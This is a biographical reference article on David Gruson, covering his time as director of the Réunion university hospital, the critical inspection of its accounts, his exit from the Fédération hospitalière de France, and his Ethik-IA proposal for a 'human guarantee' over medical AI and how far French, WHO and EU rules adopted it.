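# David Gruson: hospital director, health-law specialist and founder of Ethik-IA

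## Training, government posts and hospital management, to 2017

David Gruson is a French health administrator and specialist in health law. He is known for the "human guarantee" (*garantie humaine*), an idea he took up after leaving hospital administration in 2017. It holds that medical AI should work only under human supervision, with people checking it at critical points rather than at every step. He founded Ethik-IA to campaign for the idea. Servir Alumni, the association of former students of France's school for senior officials, credits the group's proposals with inspiring the AI provisions of the country's revised bioethics law. Gruson later joined a pilot committee for digital ethics under the CCNE, the national advisory committee on ethics in the life sciences and health.

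According to a 2015 profile in Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, Gruson, then 36, had studied at Sciences Po, the Paris school of political science, and at the national public-health school, which trains the directors of French public hospitals. The profile also lists ENA (École nationale d'administration), for decades the main route into the senior civil service, a postgraduate diploma in communication and a doctorate in health law. Neither that profile nor the one by Servir Alumni mentions admission to the bar, so "health-law specialist" describes him better than "lawyer".

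He began as a hospital director at AP-HP, the Paris public hospital group. From 2006 to 2010 he was a magistrate at the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, whose members have the status of judges but examine public accounts. From 2010 to 2012 he advised Prime Minister François Fillon on health, disability and the care of people who can no longer live independently. He held the audit and advisory posts before he ran a large institution himself.

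### The Réunion university hospital, 2012–2016

That institution was the university hospital (CHU) of Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean. A CHU is a public hospital that also trains doctors and does research. Gruson became director general on 18 April 2012, seven weeks after the hospital was formed from two others 83 kilometres apart, at Saint-Denis in the north and Saint-Pierre in the south. By 2015 it had 1,770 beds on six sites, about 900 medical staff and 5,700 others. From January 2014 he was also responsible for a struggling hospital in the east of the island, which the health ministry had asked him to help recover.

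The fullest record of his management comes from an inspection that began after he left. In September 2016 the health minister sent IGAS, the government's inspectorate for health and social affairs, to examine the CHU's governance, budget, staff management and two largest building projects since its creation. The resulting report, *Mission de contrôle du Centre Hospitalier Universitaire de la Réunion* (Dagorn, Jourdan and Piquemal, 2017), is severe. The two hospitals that merged to form the CHU had a combined surplus of €5.5 million in 2011. The CHU closed 2015 with a deficit of €20.2 million on income of €665 million.

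Costs had risen by nearly 5 per cent a year, mostly because the hospital kept hiring. Between 2011 and 2015 it added the equivalent of 698 full-time non-medical posts, an increase of 14.1 per cent. The number of patient stays rose almost as much, by 12.2 per cent, but the fastest growth was in sessions (short repeated treatments such as dialysis), which need few staff.

Part of the hiring stemmed from an agreement that predated Gruson's appointment. In May 2011 management and the unions had agreed to move contract workers into permanent civil-service posts, reducing contract staff from about a quarter of the workforce to between 10 and 15 per cent. From 2012 to 2015 the hospital put 1,270 people on track for permanent posts. But it also recruited roughly one new contract worker for each one it converted, so it bore the cost of the conversions and still missed the target, with workers on fixed-term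 contracts making up 22.4 per cent of the staff in 2015.

Gruson defended the policy in a letter to staff of 15 June 2015, which the inspectors annexed. He explained that the government wanted savings and that payroll growth would have to fall from 5 per cent a year to between 2 and 3. He promised no net job losses, further expansion of services and a new agreement with the unions for 2016–2019. He argued that Réunion's growing need for care set it apart from the mainland hospitals that were closing wards, and said that activity had grown by an average of 4 per cent a year since 2012. The inspectors' figures for stays imply growth of about 2.9 per cent a year from 2011 to 2015. The inspectors also found it contradictory that the management said it would not replace retiring staff outside the care services but decided in the same year to create 144 posts.

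The accounts drew the harshest criticism. French hospitals must set aside provisions for known future costs, and a hospital that sets aside too little, or releases old provisions too freely, overstates its financial result. Dagorn and colleagues recalculated the results for 2012 to 2014, using work the hospital had done to prepare its books for an outside auditor.

| Year | Result the hospital reported (€ million) | Result as the inspectors restated it (€ million) |
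|---|---|---|
| 2012 | +3.8 | −3.0 |
| 2013 | −0.5 | −7.1 |
| 2014 | −3.6 | −12.0 |

Most of the gap came from a single item. The hospital had received public aid in advance for its future buildings and should have put €17.5 million into provisions over the three years, but it put in only €1.3 million. The CHU had reported results close to balance until a sharp drop in 2015, whereas the restated accounts showed a deficit from its first year that grew steadily. The inspectors concluded that the year-end entries, above all for 2014 and 2015, served largely to reach a result that the management had already chosen. They directed this criticism at the management as a whole and did not say who had decided on which entry.

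The inspection also covered events after Gruson's time as director. His successor, Lionel Calenge, became acting head on 8 February 2016 and permanent head on 30 May. Gruson was in charge when the accounts for 2012, 2013 and 2014 were closed. He also ran the hospital in 2015, but others drew up that year's accounts. In the first half of 2016 the hospital tried to cut its provision against patients' unpaid bills from 71 to 16 per cent of their value, which would have improved the 2015 result by €8 million. The auditor refused, and the deficit rose from €12.2 million to €20.2 million. The auditor then declined to certify the 2015 accounts, citing uncertainty about the figures and weak internal controls. These were the first accounts the hospital had submitted for certification, so the weaknesses had built up earlier.

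Other failings date only from 2016. The forecast deficit for that year grew from €16.1 million in March to €26.7 million in November, and in July Calenge signed a new agreement with the unions to make another 300 contract workers permanent. For months, managers signed documents without valid authority, because their powers to sign had lapsed on the day Gruson left and his successor was slow to renew them. The inspectors noted that Gruson had handled this properly when he arrived in 2012. But they also held that the heavy recruitment of 2015 was adding to the 2016 payroll, so some of that year's costs originated before he left.

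### The Saint-Pierre building

The largest dispute between Gruson and the inspectors concerned the main building at Saint-Pierre. The estimated cost of extending and renovating it rose from €82 million in February 2013, when the project entered the hospital's contract with the state, to €110 million when work started. Dagorn and colleagues objected that the project had never gone before COPERMO, the interministerial committee that examined large hospital investments, and that nobody had carried out the socio-economic study the law required. They thought the hospital's leaders had hurried the contracts through in 2015 and early 2016 to make the project irreversible.

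Gruson replied in writing on 17 March 2017 that he had not acted on his own initiative. He argued that the regional health agency had accepted the project in the 2013 contract and that the ministry had confirmed it could go ahead outside the COPERMO procedure. He enclosed an email of 6 November 2013 from Jean Debeaupuis, the ministry's director for hospital care, which supports his account of the ministry's position. Debeaupuis wrote that the plan was not to take the two building projects to the committee, because they drew on no national subsidy, and that both qualified for loans from a state-backed lender.

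The inspectors replied that a letter about loans is not permission to build. The request behind the email had put the cost at €89 million and depended on the hospital maintaining a level of self-financing, which it then failed to do. They also cited a law of December 2012 and its implementing decree, which require a socio-economic study before work on this scale can start. The decree dates from 23 December 2013, seven weeks after the email, so the email cannot have settled whether the hospital had met the decree's terms. On the evidence in the annexes, Gruson had good reason in 2013 to think that COPERMO was not an obstacle, but much less reason in July 2015, with the cost up by some €20 million and the finances worse, to put the work out to tender without first telling the regional agency. François Maury, the agency's head from 2015, told the inspectors that it had received a note about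 the tender only on 29 July, two weeks after the launch. He added that the hospital's director general had admitted, in an interview with the agency's previous head, that he had not kept the agency informed. The orders to start work came in March 2016, under Calenge.

### The supervisors, and the replies

The inspectors found failings in every body to which the hospital answered. The supervisory board, which must by law check the management, never debated the growth in staff or the medical strategy. The president of the island's departmental council, who chaired the board every other year, attended none of its nine meetings in 2014 and 2015. The staff committee often discussed the payroll but never saw a staffing table, although regulations required that it regularly receive figures on posts.

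The regional health agency, or ARS, is the state body that oversees hospitals in its region and approves their budgets. The inspectors accused it of leniency. It had noted the risks in writing, yet approved the budget every year with reservations. In a letter of September 2013, for example, the agency noted that the hospital was counting on €11.9 million of income that no one had yet granted and reminded the management that approval was not a promise to pay, but it still approved the budget.

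Chantal de Singly, who headed the agency until 2015, rejected the word "indulgence". She said she had seen no sign of such a drift before the second half of 2014, and argued that the agency could hardly have acted on a decline that, by the inspectors' own finding, the accounts had hidden. This defence is reasonable for the early years, but it does not cover the building project or the performance contracts, whose targets, the inspectors found, neither the agency nor the hospital had followed up. Maury, who succeeded her, largely agreed with the inspectors. He said the agency had told the hospital in 2015 to slow its payroll growth, had met a hostile reaction from the supervisory board that August, and had eventually asked for the IGAS inspection, though he added that an inspection was normal when a CHU changed its head.

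De Singly also disputed the inspectors' view that the trouble began with the 2011 merger agreement. The agreement let each site keep its own committees, its own personnel department and the surplus it earned for investment, and it barred the hospital from moving staff between sites against their will. In her view, the merger would not have happened without it. The state had accepted a four-year transition, with the hospital due to work as one from January 2016. Gruson's term coincided almost exactly with that transition. He inherited the divided structure and had no mandate to abolish it at once, but the move to a single hospital needed preparation, and the inspectors found no sign that the management had tried to renegotiate anything. In September 2014 he told the supervisory board that the agreement with the unions was the hospital's founding pact and that the management had to honour it.

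The CHU also had structural weaknesses that no director general could have removed quickly. It was so new that professors and other doctors with university posts made up 0.5 per cent of its medical staff, compared with 18.5 per cent across all CHUs. Private clinics handled half of the island's day cases, the part of hospital work growing fastest nationally. Civil servants on Réunion receive a legal supplement of about 53 per cent on their basic pay, and the CHU had extended the overseas supplements to contract staff and contract doctors, who were not entitled to them. The inspectors put the cost of that extension at more than €23 million a year, more than the entire 2015 deficit.

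The hospital instead blamed its deficit on the cost of treating patients from Mayotte, the poorer French island to the north-west. Gruson complained in his reply that the inspectors had played down this burden, along with his work at the second hospital, but their figures on Mayotte are hard to dispute. Until the end of 2015 the CHU billed patients from Mayotte by the day, at rates that favoured the hospital, and they tended to stay long. Under the ordinary tariff it would have earned about €6 million less from them in 2015, and its deficit would have been €26 million. The complaint was stronger from January 2016, when the ordinary tariff took effect.

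Gruson had a better answer to a smaller criticism. In 2014 the regional audit chamber told the hospital to stop paying a supplement on certain bonuses, because the supplement had no legal basis, and to create a single personnel department. Gruson told his board that he would ask the ministry what to do about the chamber's "opinions in law", and that a joint department would be premature. The inspectors thought the word "opinions" belittled the auditors, and noted that they had no document showing that he had consulted the ministry. He sent them his letter to the ministry. They replied that he had been responsible for applying the recommendations in any case, and that the university hospitals of Guadeloupe and Martinique, also overseas, did not pay the supplement.

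A second letter, dated 29 March 2017, dealt with his own pay. The inspectors had found that the CHU's directors general since 2012 had received a monthly bonus that no longer had a legal basis. Gruson explained that his predecessor had also received it and that the department handling his pay had missed a change in the rules. He had offered to repay it as soon as he heard of the finding, and did so. The inspectors acknowledged the repayment but noted that it covered only 2015 and 2016 because of a two-year limit on such claims.

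Gruson also objected to the procedure. The inspectors had not questioned him before writing their draft, although much of it concerned his years in charge. They sent it on 1 February 2017 to the hospital, which was supposed to pass it on, but by his account it never reached him. The inspectors said that they regretted this, sent him the text on 23 February and offered him a meeting. They justified their approach by saying that they were inspecting an institution, whose legal representative was by then Calenge. Gruson could therefore respond only after the findings had been drafted, which is a real weakness in a document that people would read as a verdict on him. In his two letters to the inspectors, however, he did not dispute the central findings, which were the restated accounts and the staffing figures.

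### The hospital federation, 2016–2017

By the time of these exchanges, Gruson was writing from Paris as *délégué général* of the Fédération hospitalière de France (FHF), which represents French public hospitals. The *délégué général* is the federation's chief executive and runs its staff under an elected president. The board had chosen Gruson in 2015 after a call for applications and interviews with the president, Frédéric Valletoux, and the vice-president, Jean-Louis Touraine. He took up the post on 15 February 2016, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, and replaced Gérard Vincent, who stayed on as an adviser to the president until he retired that April.

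In this job he represented all public hospitals to the government during a three-year savings plan that involved ward closures and tight control of pay. This put him on the opposite side of the argument he had been having on Réunion. The federation's other concerns included hospital tariff reform, new territorial groupings of hospitals, careers and research funding. Le Quotidien du Médecin judged that he had quickly established himself as the successor to Vincent, who had held the post for many years.

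After nineteen months in the post, Gruson submitted his resignation to Valletoux on the morning of 27 September 2017. Valletoux accepted it, and the federation announced it in a brief statement that gave no reason. The same day, Le Quotidien du Médecin (2017) described a serious crisis of governance that had come to a head the previous weekend and had divided hospital leaders between him and Valletoux. Few people took sides in public, but Jacques Trévidic, president of a confederation of hospital doctors, declared his support for Gruson. Gruson said on Twitter that his honour had been cleared of "the pejorative insinuations of the recent period" about his probity in office, and he thanked the federation's executive committee. His deputy, Cédric Arcos, took over for the interim.

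The federation said the president had completely lost confidence in his chief executive, whose term would otherwise have run until February 2019. The two sides never reconciled their accounts, and Le Quotidien du Médecin soon afterwards judged them irreconcilable.

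## Ethik-IA and the proposal for a human guarantee

Gruson founded Ethik-IA at about the time he left the FHF. On 23 October 2018 he told a parliamentary mission on the revision of the bioethics law that it had been active for a little over a year, which puts its start in autumn 2017. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 38* (2018), it grew out of an informal group of health professionals interested in digital technology and people who worked on algorithms for health care. It had no funding, and its members worked on it alongside their academic posts.

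The group presented itself to the press in January 2018. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intelligence artificielle et santé, les propositions d'Ethik A* (2018) described it as Gruson's return to health care and said its team included a doctor, a legal specialist and experts in geopolitics. The CCNE's *Numérique & santé* (2018), the report of a working group that Gruson led with the computer scientist Claude Kirchner, also lists researchers in information technology, sociology, behavioural science and the economics of work. Few members appear by name. Judith Mehl and Domitille Bordet accompanied Gruson to the 2018 hearing. Victor de Castro, a doctor who had written a Sciences Po dissertation on AI in health, had appeared that June as a member of Ethik-IA before the CCNE working group, which was therefore taking evidence from an initiative that one of its own two leaders had started.

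Sources differ on whether Gruson founded or co-founded Ethik-IA. The parliamentary record calls him the founder, as do the Ville de Paris' *Auditions d’acteurs du secteur de l’intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024) and the title page of Heard and Gruson (2024), *IA et santé*, a report for the think tank Terra Nova. But he signed his article Gruson (2022), *Pilotage par les données et l’IA en santé*, as co-founder, and a conference programme, Artefact's *AI Act & Garantie Humaine* (2023), lists Mehl as "Co-founder & Managing Director". Most likely, he had the idea and Mehl, and perhaps others, helped him set up the group. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Ethik IA prône la régulation*, from early 2018, credits him with originating it.

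### What the group produced

Ethik-IA's main text is a one-page list of "five keys" for regulating AI and robots in health care. The group put it to Cédric Villani, the mathematician and deputy who was then preparing a report on AI for the government. Gènéthique's *Five key regulations for creating an ethical AI framework* (2018) summarised the list in English shortly before Villani's report. The keys are the patient's informed consent, the human guarantee, stricter rules for more sensitive data, help for workers whose jobs change, and independent outside supervision. Under the fourth key, part of the savings from AI should pay for retraining.

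Ethik-IA also worked with Imagine, an institute for genetic diseases at the Necker hospital in Paris. Imagine was using machine learning to search a database of 500,000 young patients and five million medical reports for the genetic causes of a group of kidney diseases in children. French rules prevented data managers who were not clinicians from using clinical records for such work. In July 2018, after six months' work, the partners presented a draft standard of good practice. They proposed a more secure zone where researchers could combine genetic and clinical data more easily.

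Gruson also carried out a study on jobs for another think tank, the Institut Montaigne. In an interview with the magazine Paroles d'Élus, he rejected predictions that radiologists would disappear, because too much about the technology was still uncertain. He expected larger effects in administration, management and logistics, where the study estimated that machines could take over work equivalent to 40,000 to 80,000 full-time posts.

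In June 2018 Gruson published a novel, *S.A.R.R.A., une intelligence artificielle*, which its publisher promoted as the first "bioethics thriller". It is set in 2025, when Paris faces a possible Ebola epidemic. The government, the army and the hospitals try to prepare without alarming the public, and call in an AI program, S.A.R.R.A., to help. Gruson told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the book owed much to a suspected Ebola case on Réunion in late 2014, when he ran the university hospital there, and to nearly a week in which people handled the risk poorly. The story therefore starts with human failure, and his evidence to Parliament four months later started with a similar concern.

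### Three risks, in order of importance

At the 2018 hearing, Gruson described the ethical problems of AI in health as a pyramid, with the most serious, a lack of innovation, at the top. France had taken ten years to get from a legal framework for telemedicine to a way of paying for it. His main example was kidney failure. French payment rules favoured dialysis in specialised centres, which takes three sessions a week, over home dialysis and transplants, although these often suit patients better. Comparing the number of people with the disease in each area with the number who received a transplant or home dialysis would show where care was going wrong. He argued that patients were already suffering from this neglect of data, while the dangers peculiar to AI were still only potential. Legislators should therefore consider the harm that a law slowing down digital tools would do.

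The example is a strong argument for using health data but a weaker one about AI, since Gruson himself says the comparison needs no advanced algorithm. The payment rules were also at fault, and the government was already preparing to change them through the social-security budget.

Gruson ranked over-regulation next. In April 2018 the American drug regulator had authorised an algorithm that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. Gruson imagined a patient whose family doctor suspects the disease and who emails a picture of his retina to the American company instead of seeing a specialist. Only patients with enough money and information could do this, so it would weaken the solidarity on which French health insurance rests, and French ethical rules would not apply to the tool. Strict rules may also attract users, and Kirchner said at a later hearing that he liked the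 argument that ethics makes a product more competitive.

Gruson only then turned to the risks of AI itself. If an algorithm recommends a treatment with 99 per cent certainty, based on several hundred thousand cases, a doctor is legally free to disagree but may in practice just accept the recommendation. The patient's consent can erode in the same way. Gruson compared this with Netflix, whose recommendations he was always free to refuse but seldom did.

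He also feared that algorithms would put the collective ahead of the individual. He said that learning algorithms discard outlying data, and that in medicine an outlier is a person. Machine learning does not usually discard unusual cases, but his concern is still valid, because a program tuned for average accuracy can do badly on unusual patients with hardly any effect on its score. He also gave the example of an algorithm that stops recommending an expensive treatment for a dying patient because the money would do more good elsewhere. That is a different problem, which arises only if somebody has given the program the aim of saving money.

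Gruson thought these risks would be hard to see because the tools would work so well. General satisfaction with a better health system could hide harm to particular patients. This is the main reason he gave for organised checks, since a doctor who is happy with the software has little reason to look for its mistakes.

### How the guarantee would work

Gruson asked Parliament for only two additions to the law: a duty to inform patients about the use of an algorithm, and the principle of the human guarantee. Data protection, medical devices and liability already had their own rules. He wanted the rest to come from professional guidance under the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the public body that issues recommendations on medical practice. In *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation* (2019), an article for nurses, Gruson explained that the principle should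 be worded generally so that hospitals could work out their own methods.

The process starts before treatment, when the doctor tells the patient that an algorithm is helping with the decision. This extends a duty doctors already have. Algorithms can quickly set out many possible courses of care, so Gruson suggested that doctors might seek consent in advance to a range of options, some of which would never arise. For elderly or disabled patients who might struggle to understand the choice, he wanted to make more use of the "trusted person", whom patients in France can name to help with medical decisions.

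Human supervision then applies at critical points. At a second hearing, on 4 September 2019, Gruson told the committee examining the bioethics bill that a check at every step would stop the software from improving (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2019). He did not list the critical points, which would differ from one tool to another, but offered the Imagine standard as a model for finding them. In his 2022 article, he wrote that professionals, patients and the software's designers should identify them together. A badly chosen set of points would satisfy the principle without protecting anyone, and the designers have a commercial interest in keeping the set small.

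A doctor or patient who doubts the algorithm's recommendation can ask for a second human opinion. Ethik-IA developed this part of the proposal with the Société française de télémédecine. The treating doctor would consult a more specialised colleague remotely, whose opinion would help the doctor reassess the recommendation. However, the procedure starts only when someone doubts the algorithm, and Gruson himself feared that doctors would stop questioning it.

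The human-guarantee college covers that gap by reviewing cases that nobody has questioned. Gruson proposed one for each hospital or local area, with doctors, other care staff and patients' representatives as members. Every two or three months it would take 20 or 30 files that the algorithm had handled and consider what people would have done without the algorithm. It would choose some files because something had gone wrong and others at random. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, he compared the college with the multidisciplinary meetings at which French hospital teams already discuss difficult cases. If the algorithm had begun to drift, the producer would have to correct it.

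### What a college could detect

Gruson did not estimate how many errors such a review would find, and the following example is this reference's own. Suppose a serious error occurs in a fraction *p* of cases, the college draws *n* cases at random, and reviewers recognise every error they meet. The chance of finding at least one error is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 per cent of cases contain a serious error and the college draws 30 cases, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent.

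| Random cases reviewed | Chance of finding an error that affects 1 case in 100 | Chance of finding an error that affects 1 case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (one meeting) | 26% | 3% |
| 80 (a year: 20 cases every three months) | 55% | 8% |
| 180 (a year: 30 cases every two months) | 84% | 16% |

Within a year, a college working at the fastest pace Gruson suggested would probably notice an error that affects one patient in a hundred, but it would usually miss the error in a single meeting. It would need to review about 300 random cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The college would most likely never notice an error that affects one patient in a thousand, although such an error could harm many people in a large hospital.

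Drift is even harder to detect. If the error rate doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, the expected number of errors in 180 cases would rise from 1.8 to 3.6. But a college would find four or more errors about 11 per cent of the time even if the rate had stayed at 1 per cent.

The assumption about the reviewers is also generous, because they work from the file, which may not show the correct diagnosis. If they recognised only half the errors, the yearly figure would fall from 84 per cent to 59 per cent.

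Reviewing known incidents improves the chance of catching errors that have already come to light. Finding other errors depends mostly on how many cases are reviewed. If ten hospitals using the same software pooled 1,800 random cases a year, they would have an 83 per cent chance of finding an error that occurs once in a thousand cases. A single college is better suited to judging whether doctors still think for themselves and whether patients knew about the algorithm than to finding rare errors, because those habits, if they show in the files at all, should show in most of them.

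### Code, regulators, data and liability

Gruson opposed the popular demand that developers publish their source code. He argued that a less scrupulous competitor would take a diagnostic program on which a company had spent millions of euros, and that the code would be of no use to a patient. He compared the situation to buying an MRI scanner as a hospital director. The manufacturer is responsible for the technical inspection, which for an algorithm includes the code, while the hospital checks that the machine keeps giving good results. The argument works against publishing the code but not against inspecting it confidentially, and in 2019 he accepted that approval of the software as a medical device should include checks on the software and tests of whether its results can be explained.

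He was equally doubtful about a new regulator for algorithms. He thought it would cover too many sectors to understand medicine well, and that even six months spent setting it up could do France irreparable harm because the technology was moving so fast. This is in tension with the fifth key, which calls for an independent authority to supervise the whole arrangement and commission regular studies. He resolved the tension by giving the role to HAS, which already existed and knew the field.

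Gruson wanted the state to go further on health data than it had. France had good health databases, but they were not connected. Insurance records were in one place, and scans stayed with the radiologists who had taken them. The government was planning a secure national platform, the Health Data Hub. Gruson proposed to fill it through presumed consent, which French law already allowed for organ donation, provided that the data were used to improve the health system.

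The proposal conflicts less than it seems to with his fear of eroding consent, because he was separating consent to treatment, which he wanted to keep firm, from consent to the reuse of records. The comparison with organs is still imperfect, because a transplant happens once, whereas other people can use a record repeatedly. Kirchner raised this difficulty in 2019, when he asked how anyone could manage consent for data that last for "eternity". Jean-Louis Touraine, the mission's rapporteur, had already pointed out in 2018 that companies were targeting patients with offers for connected devices using data whose source nobody could identify.

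Gruson thought existing law dealt with liability in almost every case. If a robot or an algorithm causes harm in ordinary use, the user is liable, whether a private doctor or a hospital. If the product is defective, the producer is liable under a law of 19 May 1998, which put a 1985 European directive into French law. In December 2017, the EU Court of Justice had treated prescribing software as a medical device, and Gruson expected the same reasoning to extend to diagnostic algorithms.

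The one gap Gruson found comes from the 1998 law, which excuses a producer for a "development risk", meaning a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. An algorithm that keeps learning may change so much after it is sold that the producer can claim this excuse, and the injured patient then gets nothing. Gruson proposed a European no-fault scheme that would compensate victims without requiring them to prove wrongdoing and could be funded by insurers' contributions or public money. He wanted work on it to start quickly. He advised Parliament against a purely French scheme because it would put French developers at a disadvantage and because he knew of no actual case of such harm. Under the European approach, however, the first victims would bear their own losses while the member states negotiated.

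### Serge Uzan's objections

Serge Uzan, a professor of medicine and vice-president of the national medical council, gave evidence beside Gruson at the 2019 hearing, speaking for himself and not for the council. He expected AI to give doctors more time for their patients, but warned that people would treat algorithms as oracles when many were full of biases and were black boxes whose results nobody could trace. He said that a program tested on American women had learned from patients whose diet and past treatments differed from those of European women, and that designers therefore had to record where their patients came from.

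Gruson replied to the black-box problem by saying that he did not really know how his car worked but could tell when it had stopped working. The analogy is weak because a wrong diagnosis, unlike a broken-down car, can look exactly like a right one. The college is meant to make such failures visible, but it would struggle to detect the biases that worried Uzan, because a yearly sample of 180 would include only about nine patients from a group that made up 5 per cent of the total.

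Uzan's sharpest complaint was that the bill would require doctors to explain to patients how an algorithm worked, which the vast majority would be unable to do because nobody had trained them. They would still have to take responsibility for the decision. Uzan did not object to that responsibility, but found that the bill did not give doctors the means to exercise it. This bears directly on Gruson's account of liability, in which the user is liable for harm in ordinary use. A college that meets every two or three months, after the event, does little to help doctors when they are making a decision.

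Uzan therefore wanted algorithms certified before doctors used them, as medicines are, and proposed HAS for the job. Gruson agreed that HAS should oversee their use, but thought that the 2017 judgment prevented France from adding its own approval to the European CE mark, which a medical device needs before sale.

The two men also disagreed about the bill. Uzan thought it treated AI too casually. Gruson, who had joined the data company Jouve that July, called it well balanced but suggested that Parliament could add the words "human guarantee" to it. He also wanted a yearly review, because AI was developing far too quickly for a bioethics law that Parliament revised every seven years. In each review, the government would have to report whether hospitals had set up colleges, whether training was spreading and whether the health ministry was paying for research on supervision.

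## What became of the proposal in law and practice

In February 2021 the Senate added the words "human guarantee" to the bioethics bill, as Gruson had suggested. The National Assembly removed them before the summer. The law of August 2021 does not include the words or require clinicians to supervise algorithms, although several French accounts credit it with establishing his principle.

### From the working group to opinion 129

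The idea entered the official process through the working group that Gruson led with Claude Kirchner. The CCNE had set the group up to help prepare its opinion on the revision of the bioethics law. Its members listed Ethik-IA's proposals among their starting documents and reprinted the five keys in an annex. In their report for the CCNE, they recommended that Parliament write the human guarantee into law. The guarantee would combine Gruson's case reviews and second opinions with final control by the health professional. They urged legislators to show restraint on almost everything else.

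They also had a precedent independent of Ethik-IA. Earlier in 2018, the Constitutional Council had ruled that public authorities could not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that rewrites its own rules. The group took this as a call for human supervision but not a ban on automation, since hospitals already used some equipment that made decisions with a degree of autonomy. French law was therefore already moving towards human control of algorithms, and Gruson contributed a name for it in medicine and a procedure for carrying it out.

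The committee adopted its opinion, the CCNE's *Avis 129* (2018), after a plenary session on 18 September. A month later, Gruson told the Assemblée nationale that the group's conclusions had supplied a good part of the section on digital technology and AI. *Le CCNE se méfie de l'intelligence artificielle*, a summary in Le Quotidien du Médecin, supports his account. The committee wanted as little binding law as possible, flexible rules under the health authority HAS, guaranteed human supervision whenever digital tools are used in care, and advance notice to patients. It rejected the group's suggestion that it become a general ethics committee with digital technology in its remit. The opinion is the best-documented case of Gruson's influence, though he had helped write the advice the committee was taking.

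### Article 11 and its rewritings

Article 11 of the government's *Projet de loi bioéthique*, presented in July 2019, dealt with algorithms but did not use the term "human guarantee". The professional who gave a patient the results would have had to mention the algorithm and explain how it worked, the duty that Serge Uzan thought most doctors could not fulfil. A health professional had to take part in adjusting the algorithm's settings for an individual patient, and could change them. The algorithm's actions and the data behind them had to be traceable.

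The clause on settings was the part of the bill closest to Gruson's principle, but it covered only how someone configured the software for a patient, not whether anyone had to check the result. The deputy Philippe Berta, rapporteur for this part of the bill, first strengthened the clause with his *Amendement n° 2322* (2019), which prohibited anyone from adjusting the settings without a health professional.

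Nine months later Berta removed it with his *Amendement n° 1469* (2020), which replaced the whole article with duties to inform the patient in advance and to keep a record of what the algorithm had done. Berta wrote in his explanatory note that one aim was to guarantee that a professional validates the results, but no clause in the amendment requires this.

The Senate went furthest, voting at first reading to forbid medical decisions based on an algorithm alone and restoring that ban in the text it adopted on 3 February 2021. That text also provided that "a principle of human guarantee applies" to these algorithms. It did not define the principle, and it made only the manufacturer responsible for applying it, under the rules for placing the product on the market. A hospital could have complied without convening a human-guarantee college. The senators also dropped the traceability requirement.

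A joint committee of the two chambers failed to agree the next day, and the bill went back to the Assembly, where Berta's *Amendement n° 1042* (2021) replaced the Senate's paragraphs. Its explanatory note lists removing the ban on algorithm-only decisions as the first aim, without giving a reason. The note does not mention the human guarantee, whose paragraph the amendment also removed. According to the Sénat's summary of the successive readings, *Projet de loi bioéthique* (2021), deputies also added a duty on designers to make their algorithms explainable and, at the government's request, dropped the requirement to inform patients beforehand, a change the senators found highly regrettable.

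| | Bill, July 2019 | Berta's rewrite, June 2020 | Senate, February 2021 | Law, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient told about the algorithm | Yes, with the results, including how it works | Yes, beforehand | Yes, beforehand | Yes, at no stated time |
| Clinician's intervention | Required when adjusting settings for a patient | Not required | No decision on the algorithm's output alone | Not required |
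| Record of the algorithm's actions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Designers must make it explainable | No | No | No | Yes, to users |
| Words "garantie humaine" | No | No | Yes | No |

Article 11 became article 17 in the final version, which the Assemblée nationale adopted on 29 June 2021. The article, published in the Journal officiel as part of *Loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (2021), applies to medical devices whose algorithms have learned from large data sets. A professional who decides to use such a device must ensure that the patient has been informed and, where appropriate, is told the resulting interpretation. The other professionals concerned must know about its use and have access to the patient's data and the results. Designers must ensure that users can understand how it works. The health minister is to specify by order which devices the article covers and how they may be used, after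 consulting HAS and the data-protection regulator, the CNIL.

Gruson had asked Parliament for a duty to inform patients and a human guarantee. It adopted only the first, in a weaker form than either he or the CCNE wanted, because a doctor can apparently comply by telling the patient afterwards. The law gives clinicians some of the means of supervising an algorithm, namely knowledge that it is in use, access to its results and an explanation of how it works, but does not oblige them to use those means.

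The press has given the proposal more credit. During the last readings, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Derrière la PMA se cache l'IA* announced that article 11 introduced the human guarantee, but the version it quoted no longer contained those words. After the law passed, the newspaper's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin* reported that article 17 enshrined the principle in the public-health code. It cited the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu, who summed up the idea as people keeping control of the machine. Some legislators may have intended this, but Parliament considered a sentence to that effect and deleted it. Servir Alumni's more modest claim that Ethik-IA's proposals inspired the AI provisions is defensible.

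### The World Health Organization and the European Union

Outside France, the clearest trace of Gruson's idea is in the World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021). The WHO recommends "human warranty" to assure responsibility for medical AI. Patients and clinicians are to evaluate the technology, humans are to supervise it at points upstream and downstream of the algorithm, and professionals, patients and designers are to identify the critical points together. "Warranty" is an odd word for this in English but a natural, if clumsy, translation of *garantie*. Gruson's 2022 article describes the choice of critical points in almost the same way. The article came out after the guidance, but he had used the French term since 2018 and had told Parliament about critical points in 2019, so the WHO very probably took the idea from him or from the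 French bodies that had adopted it.

The case is much weaker for the EU's AI Act, the June 2024 regulation that sets rules for AI according to risk. While the Act was still a draft, Gruson told Le Quotidien du Médecin that it recognised the human guarantee and would make it enforceable from 2025 against both designers and users. Article 14 does require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign the oversight to competent, trained people.

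These duties address the fear Gruson had described to Parliament, that doctors would simply accept what the software recommended. But the Act contains nothing like his college. His phrase is also missing, even from the French version, which uses *contrôle humain* where the English has "human oversight". The EU also had its own sources. Its data-protection regulation of 2016, older than Ethik-IA, already gave people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, and the European Commission's expert group on AI made human oversight one of its main requirements in 2019. The Act and Gruson's proposal have similar aims, but nothing in the Act's wording suggests that it drew on his work.

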